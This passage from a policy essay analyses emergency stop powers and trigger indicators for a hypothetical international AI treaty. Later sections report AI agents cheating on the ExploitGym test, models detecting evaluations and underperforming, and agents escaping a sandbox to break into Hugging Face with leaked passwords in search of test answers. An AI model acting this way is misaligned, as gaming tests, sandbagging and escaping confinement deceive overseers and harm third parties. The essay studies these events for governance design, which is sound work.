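*AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (Heath, 2026) criticised the order for relying on broad executive discretion and avoiding ordinary rulemaking and accountability. By October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) was describing the result as a de facto licensing system. The administration had still not published the framework, and outsiders didn't know which models it covered or whether it prevented developers from sharing them with other governments. The parties to an AI settlement would need to know whether such sharing was allowed, because foreign inspectors might have to examine the models.

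The government stopped two models that summer without publicly declaring an emergency. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fable 5 had been publicly available for three days. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The directive is unpublished and its legal basis unstated, according to *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a survey of legal powers to halt AI systems.

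Officials cited a demonstrated way around the model's safeguards but disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a statutory process "grounded in technical facts". Access returned in stages, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July, after Anthropic trained a filter against the method.

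The case shows how fast an executive can act with a tool designed for another purpose. But other governments could not have judged whether the danger was real, and if a treaty had been in force, they might have suspected Washington of using safety as cover for gaining an advantage in trade or intelligence.

Only the president can formally declare an emergency under the US National Emergencies Act (Gioino, 2026, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*). Senator Bernie Sanders's declaration on 2 December therefore had no legal effect, and no vote followed his speech. His bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence has been with the Senate Commerce Committee since September. He plans to reintroduce it in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers.

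A presidential declaration would have more force, but only by activating powers that Congress has already granted for emergencies in other statutes. Sanders also spoke of the possible loss of many millions of jobs, a very different emergency from a rival's secret training run. A crisis clause that referred only to an "AI emergency" could cover both.

### Stop powers in other countries

Perez examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding stop requirements in only seven. Three of these provide a way to stop a running system: the EU's AI Act, a Korean law on digital services, and Vietnam's AI law. The other four mostly suspend a service or someone's right to use it. Some of the powers apply after an incident, while others apply when someone judges that one might happen.

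| Law | What it allows or requires | Trigger | Who decides | Incident or risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Suspend use of a high-risk system | Reason to think the system presents a risk | The organisation using it | Risk |
| EU AI Act, Article 82 | Require measures to remove the risk | A system presents a risk even though it complies with the Act | National authority | Risk |
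| EU AI Act, Article 93 | Restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model | The Commission considers it necessary | European Commission | Risk |
| China, generative AI rules (2023) | Suspend a service | The provider refuses to correct a violation, or circumstances are serious | Regulators | Mostly a violation |
| China, human-like AI rules (2026) | Limit or stop a service | Discovery of a "major security threat" | The provider | Risk |
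| Vietnam, AI law, Article 12 | Suspend or recall a system | A serious incident | Developers, providers and state agencies | Incident |
| Vietnam, AI law, Article 35 | Suspend or end use of a system that predates the law | Risk of serious harm | State authority | Risk |
| Korea, Article 60 of the digital services law | Emergency shutdown | Imminent harm to life or body | Head of any central agency | Risk |

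A risk trigger is harder to verify than an incident trigger and easier to invoke on invented grounds, but waiting for an incident could be fatal. Vietnam's law has both, although its risk trigger applies only to systems already running when the law took effect in March 2026. Those systems have a grace period of twelve months, or eighteen in healthcare, education and finance.

In Europe, the decision often falls to the company using the AI system. An organisation that uses a high-risk system decides whether there is reason to suspend it, and no public authority can press the "stop" button that the AI Act requires designers to build in. Perez calls this a self-judging trigger. A company that earns money from a system has reason to miss a real alarm, which is the opposite of the president's incentive in the earlier example.

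China's powers are mainly for controlling information. Chinese regulators can order a service to stop under several statutes, usually after warnings and an order to correct the fault. This process suits illegal content better than a training run that might finish within a month.

Sometimes the obstacle to stopping an AI system is missing technology rather than missing legal authority. Perez had two language models classify 1,213 incidents of AI harm, and nobody had stopped the system in 972 of them. In 632 of those, a stop was possible in principle but lacked either a legal basis or the necessary technology. The legal basis was missing in 506 of these. Among agentic systems, which act over many steps with little supervision, the technology was missing in 30 of 35 cases. The overall split depends heavily on treating deepfakes and similar content as a legal problem, but that choice doesn't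 explain the result for agentic systems.

Perez also found that no law in force covers the servers an AI system runs on, the chips in them or their power supply. Inspectors would have to enforce a development pause at these points.

### Reports that could feed a trigger

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of frontier models to report safety incidents, but neither gives anyone the power to stop the model involved. Under SB 53, developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline. Both laws cover cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test and materially increases catastrophic risk.

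The EU's deadlines for serious incidents range from two to fifteen days, with the two-day limit applying to cases such as disruption of critical infrastructure. The American shutdown bill also allows companies fifteen days.

A fifteen-day reporting deadline is too long for a crisis clause, because a developer with a thousand H100s could break the MIRI limit in about twelve days. New York's deadline would leave time to act. All these reports go to domestic authorities, so a treaty would need its own rule for passing them to the other parties.

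### Observable triggers and end dates

The most observable trigger for an emergency shutdown is the count of deaths and damage in the American bill, which isn't law. Vietnam's trigger, a "serious incident", is also an event, but officials have to decide what is serious. California's AI Transparency Act has a trigger that is easier to check, but it concerns labelling. If a provider learns that a customer has altered a system so that it can no longer mark its output as AI-generated, the provider must revoke the customer's licence within 96 hours. Title I, the June directive and most of the European powers depend on an assessment by an official or a company.

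Only the Defense Production Act has a fixed end date, and that date doesn't limit individual orders. None of the forty instruments fully specifies when a stopped system may run again. The end of the June episode is a better model for a crisis clause than its beginning, because access returned once Anthropic had fixed an identified fault. A clause could set such a condition in advance and add a date on which the order lapses even if the condition hasn't been met.

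None of these powers would restrain the president in the earlier example. They let a government compel or stop companies, but a government that wanted to resume training could choose not to use its powers to stop them. An American president might try to use Title I to make a reluctant laboratory take part. To restrain the president in the example, the legislature would have to write the pause into domestic law and allow it to be lifted only through the treaty's trigger. A judge could then examine the evidence before the country's laboratories restarted.

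## How much to fix in advance and how much to leave to judgment

After listing the emergency powers, a drafter must decide how tightly to define their triggers. A clause could let inspectors enter a site whenever more than 1,000 chips are missing from the register, or it could use a term as open as "security risk", which lets the Director-General rewrite the limits under the MIRI draft. Posner (2013), in *Deference to the Executive in the United States After September 11*, distinguishes rules, which require a decision-maker to ignore some considerations that matter, from standards, which require her to weigh them all. A speed limit is a rule, and "drive carefully" is a standard. The speed limit punishes a skilled driver doing sixty-five on an empty road and spares a novice doing sixty at night in bad weather. A drafter who chooses a rule accepts such mistakes in exchange for an answer that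 everyone can predict.

### The case for discretion

John Locke made the classic argument for discretion in the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). He argued that lawmakers cannot foresee every accident, and that a legislature is often too large and slow to respond to one. For example, the law forbids pulling down an innocent man's house even when this would stop a fire next door from spreading. Locke therefore thought rulers should have "prerogative", a power to act for the public good without legal permission and sometimes against the law.

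Locke repeated a saying that the reigns of good princes are the most dangerous to liberty, because worse successors cite them as precedents. He also held that no judge on earth could settle a dispute between a ruler and the people over whether the ruler had used prerogative well. The parties to an AI settlement can appoint such a judge before an emergency, but the judge must be able to rule in time to affect what happens.

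*Political Theology* (1922), by the German jurist Carl Schmitt, opens with the claim that the sovereign is "he who decides on the exception". Schmitt thought that no law could describe in advance an emergency grave enough to threaten the state, so the most a constitution could do was name the person who decides. His argument has some force, because even a trigger of 1,000 missing chips needs someone to rule on whether broken chips count. But the person who makes that ruling doesn't also have to use the emergency powers and choose when they end. In republican Rome, for example, a consul named the dictator and ordinarily chose someone other than himself.

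Recent defenders of discretion appeal to the executive's competence more than to sovereignty. Posner and Vermeule's *Accommodating Emergencies* (2003) criticises the "strict" view that constitutional rules should apply unchanged in an emergency, and argues that courts and legislatures should mostly defer to the executive, which acts faster, keeps secrets better and commands the specialists. This is not an argument for dictatorship, and in *The Scope of Deference* (Opinio Juris, 2007) they described the dispute as one about where to stand on a continuum. They added that emergencies are hard to predict, so rules written in advance will fit them badly.

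The legal scholar Stephen Holmes replied that people need rules most when the stakes are high and time is short. He described two emergency room nurses preparing a transfusion for his badly injured daughter. One read the blood type from the bag and the other read it from his daughter's chart, and then they swapped and read both again. The check took time she might have needed, but it catches a common and deadly mistake.

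Posner replied that the nurses' protocol works because hospitals have long experience with transfusions. After September 11 the US government didn't know how many attackers remained or what they planned, and it had no protocol for finding out. Patients also have no reason to exploit a medical protocol, whereas terrorists benefit from knowing the rules used to catch them.

Both replies also apply to AI. The first emergency under an AI settlement will have no precedent, and a cheat who knows that inspectors respond to 1,000 missing chips may take 990. But Posner concedes that the case for deference would be weaker after a second al-Qaeda attack, because the government would know more. Likewise, the parties could tighten an AI clause as they gained experience. His argument also relies on voters to restrain a president, which works poorly across borders. If the president in the earlier example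 restarts training on a false alarm, much of the harm falls on foreigners, who can't vote her out, and her own voters might approve because it gives their country a lead.

### The case for rules

Kaplow (1992) argues in *Rules versus Standards* that rules take more work to write and standards take more work to apply. Rules therefore tend to be worth writing for situations that recur often, such as traffic. The parties might invoke a crisis clause once in a decade or never, which weakens the case for writing it as a rule. But they would have to interpret a standard during the crisis, when time is short. A week of argument over what "security risk" means could use up much of the time available to stop a prohibited training run, so saving that week would be worth a month of negotiation beforehand. Kaplow also points out that people are more likely to follow a law when they can easily work out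 what it requires before they act.

The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave a deeper reason in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). They argued that discretion can lead to worse results even when a government has good intentions. Suppose a government wants nobody to build on a flood plain, and announces that it won't pay for flood defences there. People build anyway, because they expect the government to protect their houses. They are right, since by then protection is the best choice. The government has acted sensibly at every stage and still ends up with houses on the flood plain and a bill for flood defences. It would have avoided both if it could have bound itself at the start.

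A development pause has a similar weakness. If each government may resume training whenever it thinks that is best, its rivals have reason to keep laboratories on standby, which makes the government more likely to think it should resume.

A rule that binds a government may turn out to be wrong. For example, a rule based on chip counts would fail if someone invented a training method that needs few chips. Kydland and Prescott's argument for binding rules is strong when drafters can list the possible shocks in advance, which they probably can't do for AI.

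### Breaking the law openly

Oren Gross's *Chaos and Rules* (2003) argues for keeping the rules strict while accepting that officials facing a grave danger may sometimes act outside the law, provided they admit it openly. The public then decides whether to punish them or to approve what they did, for example through a pardon or an indemnity law of the kind Dicey described. Judges don't have to stretch the law to fit the emergency, so they don't set a dangerous precedent. Because officials can't count on being forgiven, they also have reason to make sure the danger is real before they act.

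A frightened or grateful public may forgive a president too easily, though, especially if foreigners suffered the harm. Under a treaty, the other parties are the natural judges, but they can't put her on trial, and resuming training themselves to punish her would defeat the treaty's purpose.

Gross's demand for openness is still worth adopting. An agreement could require any state that exceeds its emergency powers to say so publicly the same day and to answer for it before parties with no stake in the dispute.

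### A declarer with something to gain

A small model shows how much a declarer's private interest can matter. Let *p* be the chance that an emergency is real. Acting on a real emergency saves *L*, and acting on a false one costs *C*. An impartial declarer acts when the expected saving, *pL*, exceeds the expected cost, (1 − *p*)*C*. This rearranges to:

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

Now suppose the declarer gains *b* from acting, whether or not the emergency is real. For the president, *b* might be the value of a head start for her laboratories. She acts when *pL* + *b* exceeds (1 − *p*)*C*, or:

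*p* > (*C* − *b*) / (*C* + *L*)

If acting prevents a loss of 60 (*L*) in a real emergency and causes a loss of 40 (*C*) in a false one, an impartial declarer acts when the emergency is more than 40 percent likely to be real. If the president personally gains 30 from acting, her threshold falls to 10 percent. At that threshold, acting causes an expected loss of 36 and prevents an expected loss of 6, so she is willing to impose a net loss of 30 on everyone to gain 30 herself. If she stood to gain more than 40, she would act on an alarm she knew was false.

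The bias can also be negative. A company that would lose 30 by switching off its own profitable system has a *b* of −30, so it waits until the danger is 70 percent likely.

A strict rule is not always better than a biased president. If alarms of every probability, from 0 to 100 percent, were equally common, an impartial declarer would save an average of 18 per alarm and the president would save 13.5. A rule that blocked every alarm below 70 percent would also save 13.5, because it would lose about as much by blocking alarms worth acting on as she would by overreacting. Having no crisis clause would save nothing. But if no alarm were more than 30 percent likely to be real, the president would lose about 13 per alarm, and everyone would be better off without the clause. The choice between rules and discretion therefore depends on how crude the rule is, how biased the declarer is and how often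 alarms are weak.

The model leaves out a lot. It assumes *p* is known, but the president may have secret evidence or may have talked herself into believing weak evidence. In the model she has only one chance to act, so she can't wait a week for inspectors. It also omits the rival's response. A rival who expects her to restart training at 10 percent may restart first.

The model also counts everyone's losses together, although the accused country would lose more from a false alarm. Someone who believes that superintelligence could kill everyone might set *L* so high that the threshold falls almost to zero, which would justify acting on almost any rumour. But if a false alarm could restart the race and lead to the same catastrophe, *C* is enormous too, and only the ratio of *C* to *L* matters.

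### Putting a price on the exit

Some economists who took Kydland and Prescott's argument seriously still wanted commitments to allow exceptions for real shocks. In *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992), Susanne Lohmann modelled a government that hands monetary policy to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the government does. The government can still overrule the banker, but incurs a penalty for doing so. Nobody would believe the promise of low inflation if the government could overrule the banker without penalty, but a banker who could never be overruled might keep the promise even through a depression. With a moderate penalty, the banker sets policy freely in ordinary times and, in a severe shock, moves it just far enough toward the government's preference that the government doesn't overrule.

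B. Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner applied similar reasoning to trade in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (2001). When governments sign a trade agreement, they don't know which industry will later demand protection. An escape clause lets them raise barriers temporarily without leaving the agreement, so they will sign and keep agreements that they would otherwise find too risky. But using the clause must require governments to give something up, or they will invoke it whenever an industry complains. Under world trade rules, for example, a country that raises emergency tariffs is expected to compensate its trading partners. If it doesn't, they may withdraw concessions of similar value, although they often have to wait three years.

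In the model, a charge of 30 for invoking the clause would cancel the president's private gain and bring her threshold back to 40 percent. But an honest government with nothing to gain would face the same charge, so it would wait until the danger was 70 percent likely and would miss real emergencies.

A deposit that the state forfeits only if the alarm proves false works somewhat better. With a deposit of 50, the president's threshold is again 40 percent, but an honest government's rises only to 60 percent. Someone must later establish whether the alarm was false, which is one reason to preserve evidence even when there is no time to examine it.

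Under an AI settlement, the deposit could be chips held in another country or a temporary loss of voting rights, and it could discourage frivolous demands for inspections. A deposit is much less promising as a check on overrides, because a lead in advanced AI may be worth more than anything a state could deposit. If the president stood to gain 200, only a loss of about that size would restrain her, and the same loss would keep an honest government from acting even when it was certain of an emergency. A clause that lets a state resume training therefore needs a factual test as well as a deposit.

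### What courts do with open standards

The European Convention on Human Rights lets a state suspend some rights in a war or other "public emergency threatening the life of the nation". In *Lawless v. Ireland* (1961), the European Court of Human Rights interpreted this as an exceptional crisis that affects the whole population and threatens the organised life of the community. This test sounds demanding, and judges have occasionally enforced it. The best-known rejection of a government's claim of emergency came in 1969. The European Commission of Human Rights, which then examined cases before the Court did, found that the colonels who had seized power in Greece had not faced such an emergency.

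The European Court of Human Rights usually gives governments wide discretion, called a "margin of appreciation", to decide whether an emergency exists, but it examines their response more closely. In *A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009), it accepted that Britain had faced an emergency after September 11, although no other member state had suspended rights in response. It still ruled against Britain for detaining foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely, because British suspects who posed the same threat remained free.

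American judges have tended to do the same. President Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, and used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 to impose tariffs on imports from almost every country. On 20 February 2026, six of the nine Supreme Court justices held in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that the Act doesn't authorise tariffs. The government had argued that nobody could review the declarations, and the Court did not decide whether the emergencies were real. A commentary in Asia Times pointed out that the United States has run a trade deficit every year since the mid-1970s. That makes the deficit an odd example of the "unusual and extraordinary threat" that the Act requires.

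The emergency declarations outlived the tariffs, according to *Understanding the New Section 122 Tariffs* (2026). The trade court later let the president use the same Act to end a duty exemption for cheap imports (Law360, *Trade Court Fine With Trump Ending De Minimis Tariff Break*). Elena Chachko counts 54 active national emergencies, up from 30 in 2013 (Notice & Comment, *Learning Resources and the New Emergency Law*).

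Trump replaced the tariffs within days under Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974. Section 122 caps duties at 15 percent and 150 days, and applies only to "fundamental international payments problems", as ABC News' *Appeals court says U.S. government can keep collecting 10% tariffs for now* (2026) explains. Judges could test this narrower trigger. On 7 May the trade court ruled by two to one that the president hadn't met the trigger, even if everything in his proclamation was true. He had cited a trade deficit and similar figures, none of which was a "balance-of-payments" deficit in the sense Congress meant in 1974, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Trade Court Rules Against Section 122 Tariffs*.

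A specific trigger still didn't settle the matter. Skadden's *US Trade Court Strikes Down Section 122 Tariffs* (2026) reports that the government no longer publishes the summary figures behind the 1974 wording, which was central to the dissenting judge's argument. In June an appeals court let collection of the tariff continue because it thought the government was likely to win. The tariff expired on schedule on 24 July, and new duties under a different law, Section 301, took effect the same day, according to Morgan Lewis' *US Administration Rebuilds Global Tariff Program Under Section 301* (2026).

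An AI treaty should therefore specify who publishes each indicator and what replaces it if publication stops. It should also apply one time limit to all emergency powers that permit the same action, so that a state can't switch to another power when the first expires. Chachko suggests a further safeguard she calls "authority-matching". If a specific law normally governs an action, judges should presume that a broad emergency law doesn't let the president avoid the specific law's limits. Treaty drafters could write this presumption into the text, which would stop a Director-General from using a vague power over "security risks" to grant an override that another article restricts.

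An open-ended word such as "emergency" can also cover a danger with no end in sight. In *Grand Trunk Corporation v. TSA* (2025), two railway companies argued that a continuing threat of cyberattacks didn't count as an emergency. A US appeals court disagreed, although the TSA had been issuing updated directives every year since 2022. But the judges relied only on the reasons given in the directives and set aside the classified material. An international reviewer could do the same, since few governments would trust a ruling based on another country's secrets.

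In *Manufactured Emergencies*, Robert Tsai argues that judges should stop deferring to officials when they have reason to believe the officials are lying about an emergency or grossly exaggerating it. Judges would still defer when officials make honest mistakes, but they would need access to the facts to tell the difference. A treaty has to provide that access in advance, especially if it lets a state decide for itself whether it faces an emergency.

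### Mixing rules with judgment

One compromise is *a rule that permits*, which lists facts that must exist before anyone can use a power but leaves the declaring body free to hold back even when they do. This helps when the declaring body is too eager to act. The president in the model would act on every alarm the rule let through, so her bias would do no harm if the rule let through only alarms more than 40 percent likely to be real. The rule would not help with a company reluctant to switch off its own system, because the company could decline to act.

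If the body that declares a crisis is reluctant to do so, the agreement needs a rule that requires action once an indicator crosses a set line, and that nobody can refuse. For instance, if 1,000 chips were missing, inspectors would go to the suspected site even if the accused country sat on the Council and objected. But an error or a staged incident would trigger the same response, so the required action should impose little burden and be easy to reverse, such as an inspection or a short freeze on new training runs.

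For more dangerous powers, drafters can require *a rule plus a reasoned judgment*. The facts specified in the rule must be true, and the declaring body must explain in writing why those facts indicate a real danger and why a milder response wouldn't work. One US trade statute takes a similar approach. As Chief Justice Roberts noted in the tariff case, it lets the president impose duties only after a commission investigates, holds public hearings and reports. It also caps the duties at 50 percent and requires him to phase them down after a year.

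As it stands, that procedure is too slow for AI, but an override needs both evidence and someone else's judgment of what it means, because the facts alone are often ambiguous. For example, chips can go missing because smugglers resold them. Under this design, the president would have to show that chips were missing and that the undeclared site was drawing power, then convince someone else that these facts together indicated a secret training run.

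None of these designs covers a danger the drafters failed to imagine. Posner argues that even strict protocols are really presumptions, citing cases such as emergency-room staff who can skip washing their hands if they learn the tap water is tainted. A settlement could therefore keep an open power like the Director-General's, provided that the power could only tighten limits and soon lapsed. A state that wanted to resume training would still have to meet the listed conditions.

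## Choosing indicators that outsiders can check

Once a drafter has decided to write facts into a trigger, she has to choose which ones. Finke offers four criteria for judging a condition in an AI agreement. *Accuracy* means that the condition tracks the real level of risk, even when people are trying to game it. *Verifiability* means that nobody can reasonably dispute whether the condition holds, and that all parties trust the evidence. *Preservation of sovereignty* means that states keep enough freedom to act on their own view of the risk, and *precedent* means that a similar condition has worked in earlier treaties. He grades several kinds of condition, four of which matter most here:

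| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Absence of AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

"Extraordinary events", the usual wording of withdrawal clauses, is the only condition he grades low on both accuracy and verifiability. It scores high on sovereignty because the withdrawing state decides for itself whether the events have happened, but this also makes the wording easy to abuse.

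Finke grades conditions for loosening a cap on AI training by accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. The parties can spend a year on that decision. In an emergency, however, one party may act within days and the others must judge whether it told the truth, so verifiability should rank higher. Speed also matters, because a twelve-day training run would be over long before anyone could read an indicator that takes six months.

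Some indicators are more useful for starting an emergency than for ending a pause, and AI incidents are one example. Finke calls a period without incidents weak evidence that looser limits would be safe, but a serious incident is much better evidence of danger.

### Compute, chips and power

*Training compute above a limit* is the indicator most directly tied to the pause. The developer knows the figure first, usually before the run starts, and inspectors inside the data centre could check it within days. An outsider can only calculate a maximum by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and running time. In a month, a data centre with 10,000 H100s could do about 26 times as much training as the MIRI limit allows, or it could just run an existing model for customers, and the outsider's figure would be the same. Scher and colleagues would therefore start by giving inspectors continuous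 physical access to the chips.

A cheat could understate training compute by splitting one run into several smaller ones or passing training off as ordinary use. An accuser could overstate it by assuming that every chip was training all the time. Even an accurate figure above the limit doesn't prove an emergency. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the MIRI limit. A company that repeated that run with the same methods would violate the treaty without creating anything new.

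*A gap in the chip register* appears when inspectors count fewer chips than the records show. Few factories make advanced AI chips, so new ones are fairly easy to track, but the register would start with an unknown number of older chips already missing. Someone who diverted chips could report them as scrapped. A government that wanted a crisis could hide some of its own chips and blame a rival's smugglers.

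The trigger of 1,000 missing chips used in earlier examples is too high. A cheat who kept 990 could reach the MIRI draft's compute limit about every twelve days without setting it off. The draft allows no more than 16 H100s together outside monitored sites, and 16 would take almost two years to reach the compute limit. A trigger of 17 would be much safer, though broken chips and clerical errors would cause more false alarms. The timing of counts also matters, because if inspectors counted every three months, someone who took 1,000 chips the day after a count could finish seven prohibited runs before the next one.

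*New data centre power* is the easiest of these indicators to see from outside. Satellites can photograph a large site months before it opens, and grid operators know who has asked for a connection. These sources could reveal the gigawatt sites in Finke's scenario, but they would be of little use at the MIRI limit. A thousand H100s and their cooling draw roughly 1.4 megawatts, about as much as a thousand American homes, and many factories use more. A cheat could also hide its demand by generating electricity on site or building beside a steelworks, and an accuser could falsely claim that a factory is a data centre.

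All three indicators would get worse if training came to need fewer chips, which *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* treats as a real possibility.

### What a model can do

*Capability tests* measure the danger more directly than chip counts do. Developers can run them in days or weeks, as can outside evaluators if the developer gives them access. Nobody can test a model they don't know exists, so these tests would rarely support an override against a secret rival. They are better suited to declared laboratories, where a dangerous score could justify a halt or wider inspections.

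A model's test score depends on how hard the tester tries. A developer that wants a low score can give the model poor tools and little time, or train it to fail. Someone who wants an alarming score can train the model on the questions.

Test results can also mislead because newer models more often show signs of detecting when they are being tested. A model that detects a test might behave better than it would in ordinary use, or perform below its actual ability, so a reassuring score is weaker evidence of safety.

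Models can also push a score up. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents cheated in July on ExploitGym, a test of how well models exploit software flaws. Within four hours, they found a cheat that worked across the whole test, then spent days trying to make the scorer accept it. A score inflated by cheating could cause a false alarm, although the cheating itself may be more worrying than a high score. Examiners would need to review how the model reached its answers before a declaring body relied on the score.

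### Incidents and stolen models

*Counts of AI incidents* are available to anyone within days. Finke rates the absence of incidents as highly verifiable, which seems too generous. He cites a count of 370 incidents in 2025, but the total depends on who is counting. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, lists OpenAI's July break-in at Hugging Face as a single incident. A monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, had at least seven entries for it by 6 August, with summaries labelled as AI-generated. The first entry, the OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), is dated 20 July. Another, the OECD's *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears* (2026), gives the date of the break-in as 22 July, nine days after it ended.

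Incident counts also rise when companies disclose more. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts days after OpenAI did, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. If a treaty set its trigger at five incidents in a month, companies would have a reason not to report them, and a government could activate it by releasing several old cases at once. A treaty would work better if it named the kinds of incident that matter and appointed someone to merge duplicate reports.

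*Confirmed theft of model weights* is a stronger sign of danger. Weights are the numbers that training produces, so a thief who copies them could obtain a dangerous model without a training run and without affecting the compute indicator. The developer is likely to notice first, from its network logs, but this may take months because copying leaves the original in place. A developer could hide a theft to protect its reputation, and a government could have a laboratory pass weights to an ally and then report them stolen. Investigators can confirm a theft more easily if the model turns up elsewhere, because they can compare the two sets of weights.

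Current law would produce few such reports. California's SB 53 requires developers to report the theft of a frontier model's weights only if it leads to death or bodily injury, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains.

### How many alarms are real

Even an indicator that is usually right will produce mostly false alarms if real emergencies are rare. Suppose that 1 percent of weeks contain a real emergency, or about one week every two years. An indicator catches 90 percent of the real emergencies and gives a false alarm in 5 percent of the quiet weeks. The share of alarms that are real is:

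(0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 15%

Over 10,000 weeks, 100 would contain a real emergency, and the indicator would catch 90 of them. It would also give 495 false alarms in the other 9,900 weeks, so only about 15 percent of its alarms would be real. The impartial declarer in the earlier model acted only when an emergency was more than 40 percent likely to be real, so she would not act on this alarm alone.

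Requiring a second indicator to agree makes a large difference, provided the two indicators' errors are independent. The table is based on the assumption that all the indicators are equally accurate on their own.

| What the clause requires | Real emergencies caught, out of 100 | False alarms in 9,900 quiet weeks | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One indicator | 90 | 495 | 15% |
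| Two independent indicators | 81 | 25 | 77% |
| Two indicators that share a tenth of their false alarms | 81 | 70 | 54% |
| Two indicators that share half of their false alarms | 81 | 254 | 24% |
| Two indicators with exactly the same source | 90 | 495 | 15% |

Requiring a second independent indicator removes about 95 percent of the false alarms, but it also means missing nine more real emergencies in every hundred. Most of the benefit disappears if half of each indicator's false alarms come from mistakes in a shared source, such as a mislabelled photograph used by two satellite analysts.

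A gap in the chip register and an unexplained power draw are a fairly good pair of indicators. Evidence of the gap comes from shipping records and inspectors' counts, and evidence of the power draw comes from satellites or a grid operator, so anyone faking both would have to fool different people. Training compute and the chip register are a worse pair because outsiders estimate compute from the number of chips, so a wrong chip count would distort both.

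The 1 percent is a guess, and the answer depends heavily on it. If emergencies occurred in 5 percent of weeks, nearly half the alarms from a single indicator would be real. The calculation also assumes that false alarms are honest mistakes. A president who wanted to restart training could stage a false alarm, which would raise the false-alarm rate when other governments most needed the indicator to be right.

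For a mild response, the clause could accept either of two independent indicators. That would catch 99 of the 100 real emergencies, but only about 9 percent of the alarms would be real. Eleven inspections for each real emergency might be tolerable, but that many overrides would destroy the pause.

### The pandemic bonds that paid late

Extra conditions can also delay a trigger until help arrives too late. In 2017 the World Bank sold $320 million of *pandemic bonds*, which paid investors high interest. If an outbreak met set conditions, investors would lose some or all of their money, which would go to poor countries fighting the disease. Similar contracts brought the total cover to $425 million.

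For a coronavirus, the conditions included at least 250 confirmed deaths in countries eligible to borrow from the Bank, including at least 20 in a second country. Twelve weeks also had to pass after the outbreak began, and cases had to be growing according to a set formula.

China passed 250 deaths from Covid-19 around the start of February 2020, and Iran passed 20 later that month. The World Health Organization had already declared an international emergency on 30 January. But the required twelve weeks didn't end until late March, and the company that did the calculations didn't confirm the payout until mid-April, when more than 100,000 people had died worldwide. The bonds and related contracts then provided $195.84 million for 64 of the world's poorest countries.

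The bonds had earlier paid nothing for the Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018. The outbreak killed more than 2,000 people, but too few of the deaths occurred in a second country to trigger a payment.

Investors had good reason to want strict conditions, which let them price the risk, gave no official discretion over their money, and could not plausibly be met by staging a pandemic. But a small payment based on the death counts would have sent some money in February, about seven weeks earlier, with the rest to follow once the growth test was met. An AI clause could similarly require one indicator for an inspection and a second for anything harder to reverse.

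### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was using ExploitGym to test GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. It had confined the models to a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep them off the internet. Agents running on the models escaped through a flaw in a server that supplied them with software. They then used leaked passwords and other flaws to break into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and look for the answers to the test. About 1,200 agents exchanged notes on an improvised message board.

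OpenAI's technical report dates the break-in to 11–13 July. Readers can check each indicator using these dates and the training dates in Willison (2026), *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

| Indicator | What it would have registered | When |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute above a limit | The start of two training runs, if they were above the limit | 7 May and 11 June |
| Gap in the chip register | Nothing | Never |
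| New data centre power | Nothing | Never |
| Capability tests | Scores corrupted by cheating, then a dangerous score for a later model, Astra | July, then August |
| Incident reports | An attack by unidentified AI agents | 16 July |
| Confirmed theft of weights | Nothing, since the known thefts were of passwords, internal data and code | Never |

Compute would have given the earliest warning, but only because it flags every large training run. The capability result came too late. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Astra had reached OpenAI's critical threshold for carrying out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own, and that the company had paused some internal work on it. The result was a useful warning about Astra, but OpenAI set the threshold and judged the result itself.

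Hugging Face, the victim, published the first public report of the attack on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that autonomous agents had broken in and that the company didn't know which model was behind them. OpenAI didn't connect its own agents with the attack until 20 July, and it told the public the next day. During those days, a government could have pointed to a real and serious AI attack and blamed a foreign rival for it. Incident reports can establish that an attack happened well before anyone knows who did it, so they are a poor basis for acting against a named country.

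Once Hugging Face noticed the attack, its AI agents analysed a log of more than 17,000 events in hours, where the company would normally have needed days. The company first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the attack data, so it switched to a Chinese model it could run on its own machines. Treaty inspectors would need to have such a model ready before an emergency.

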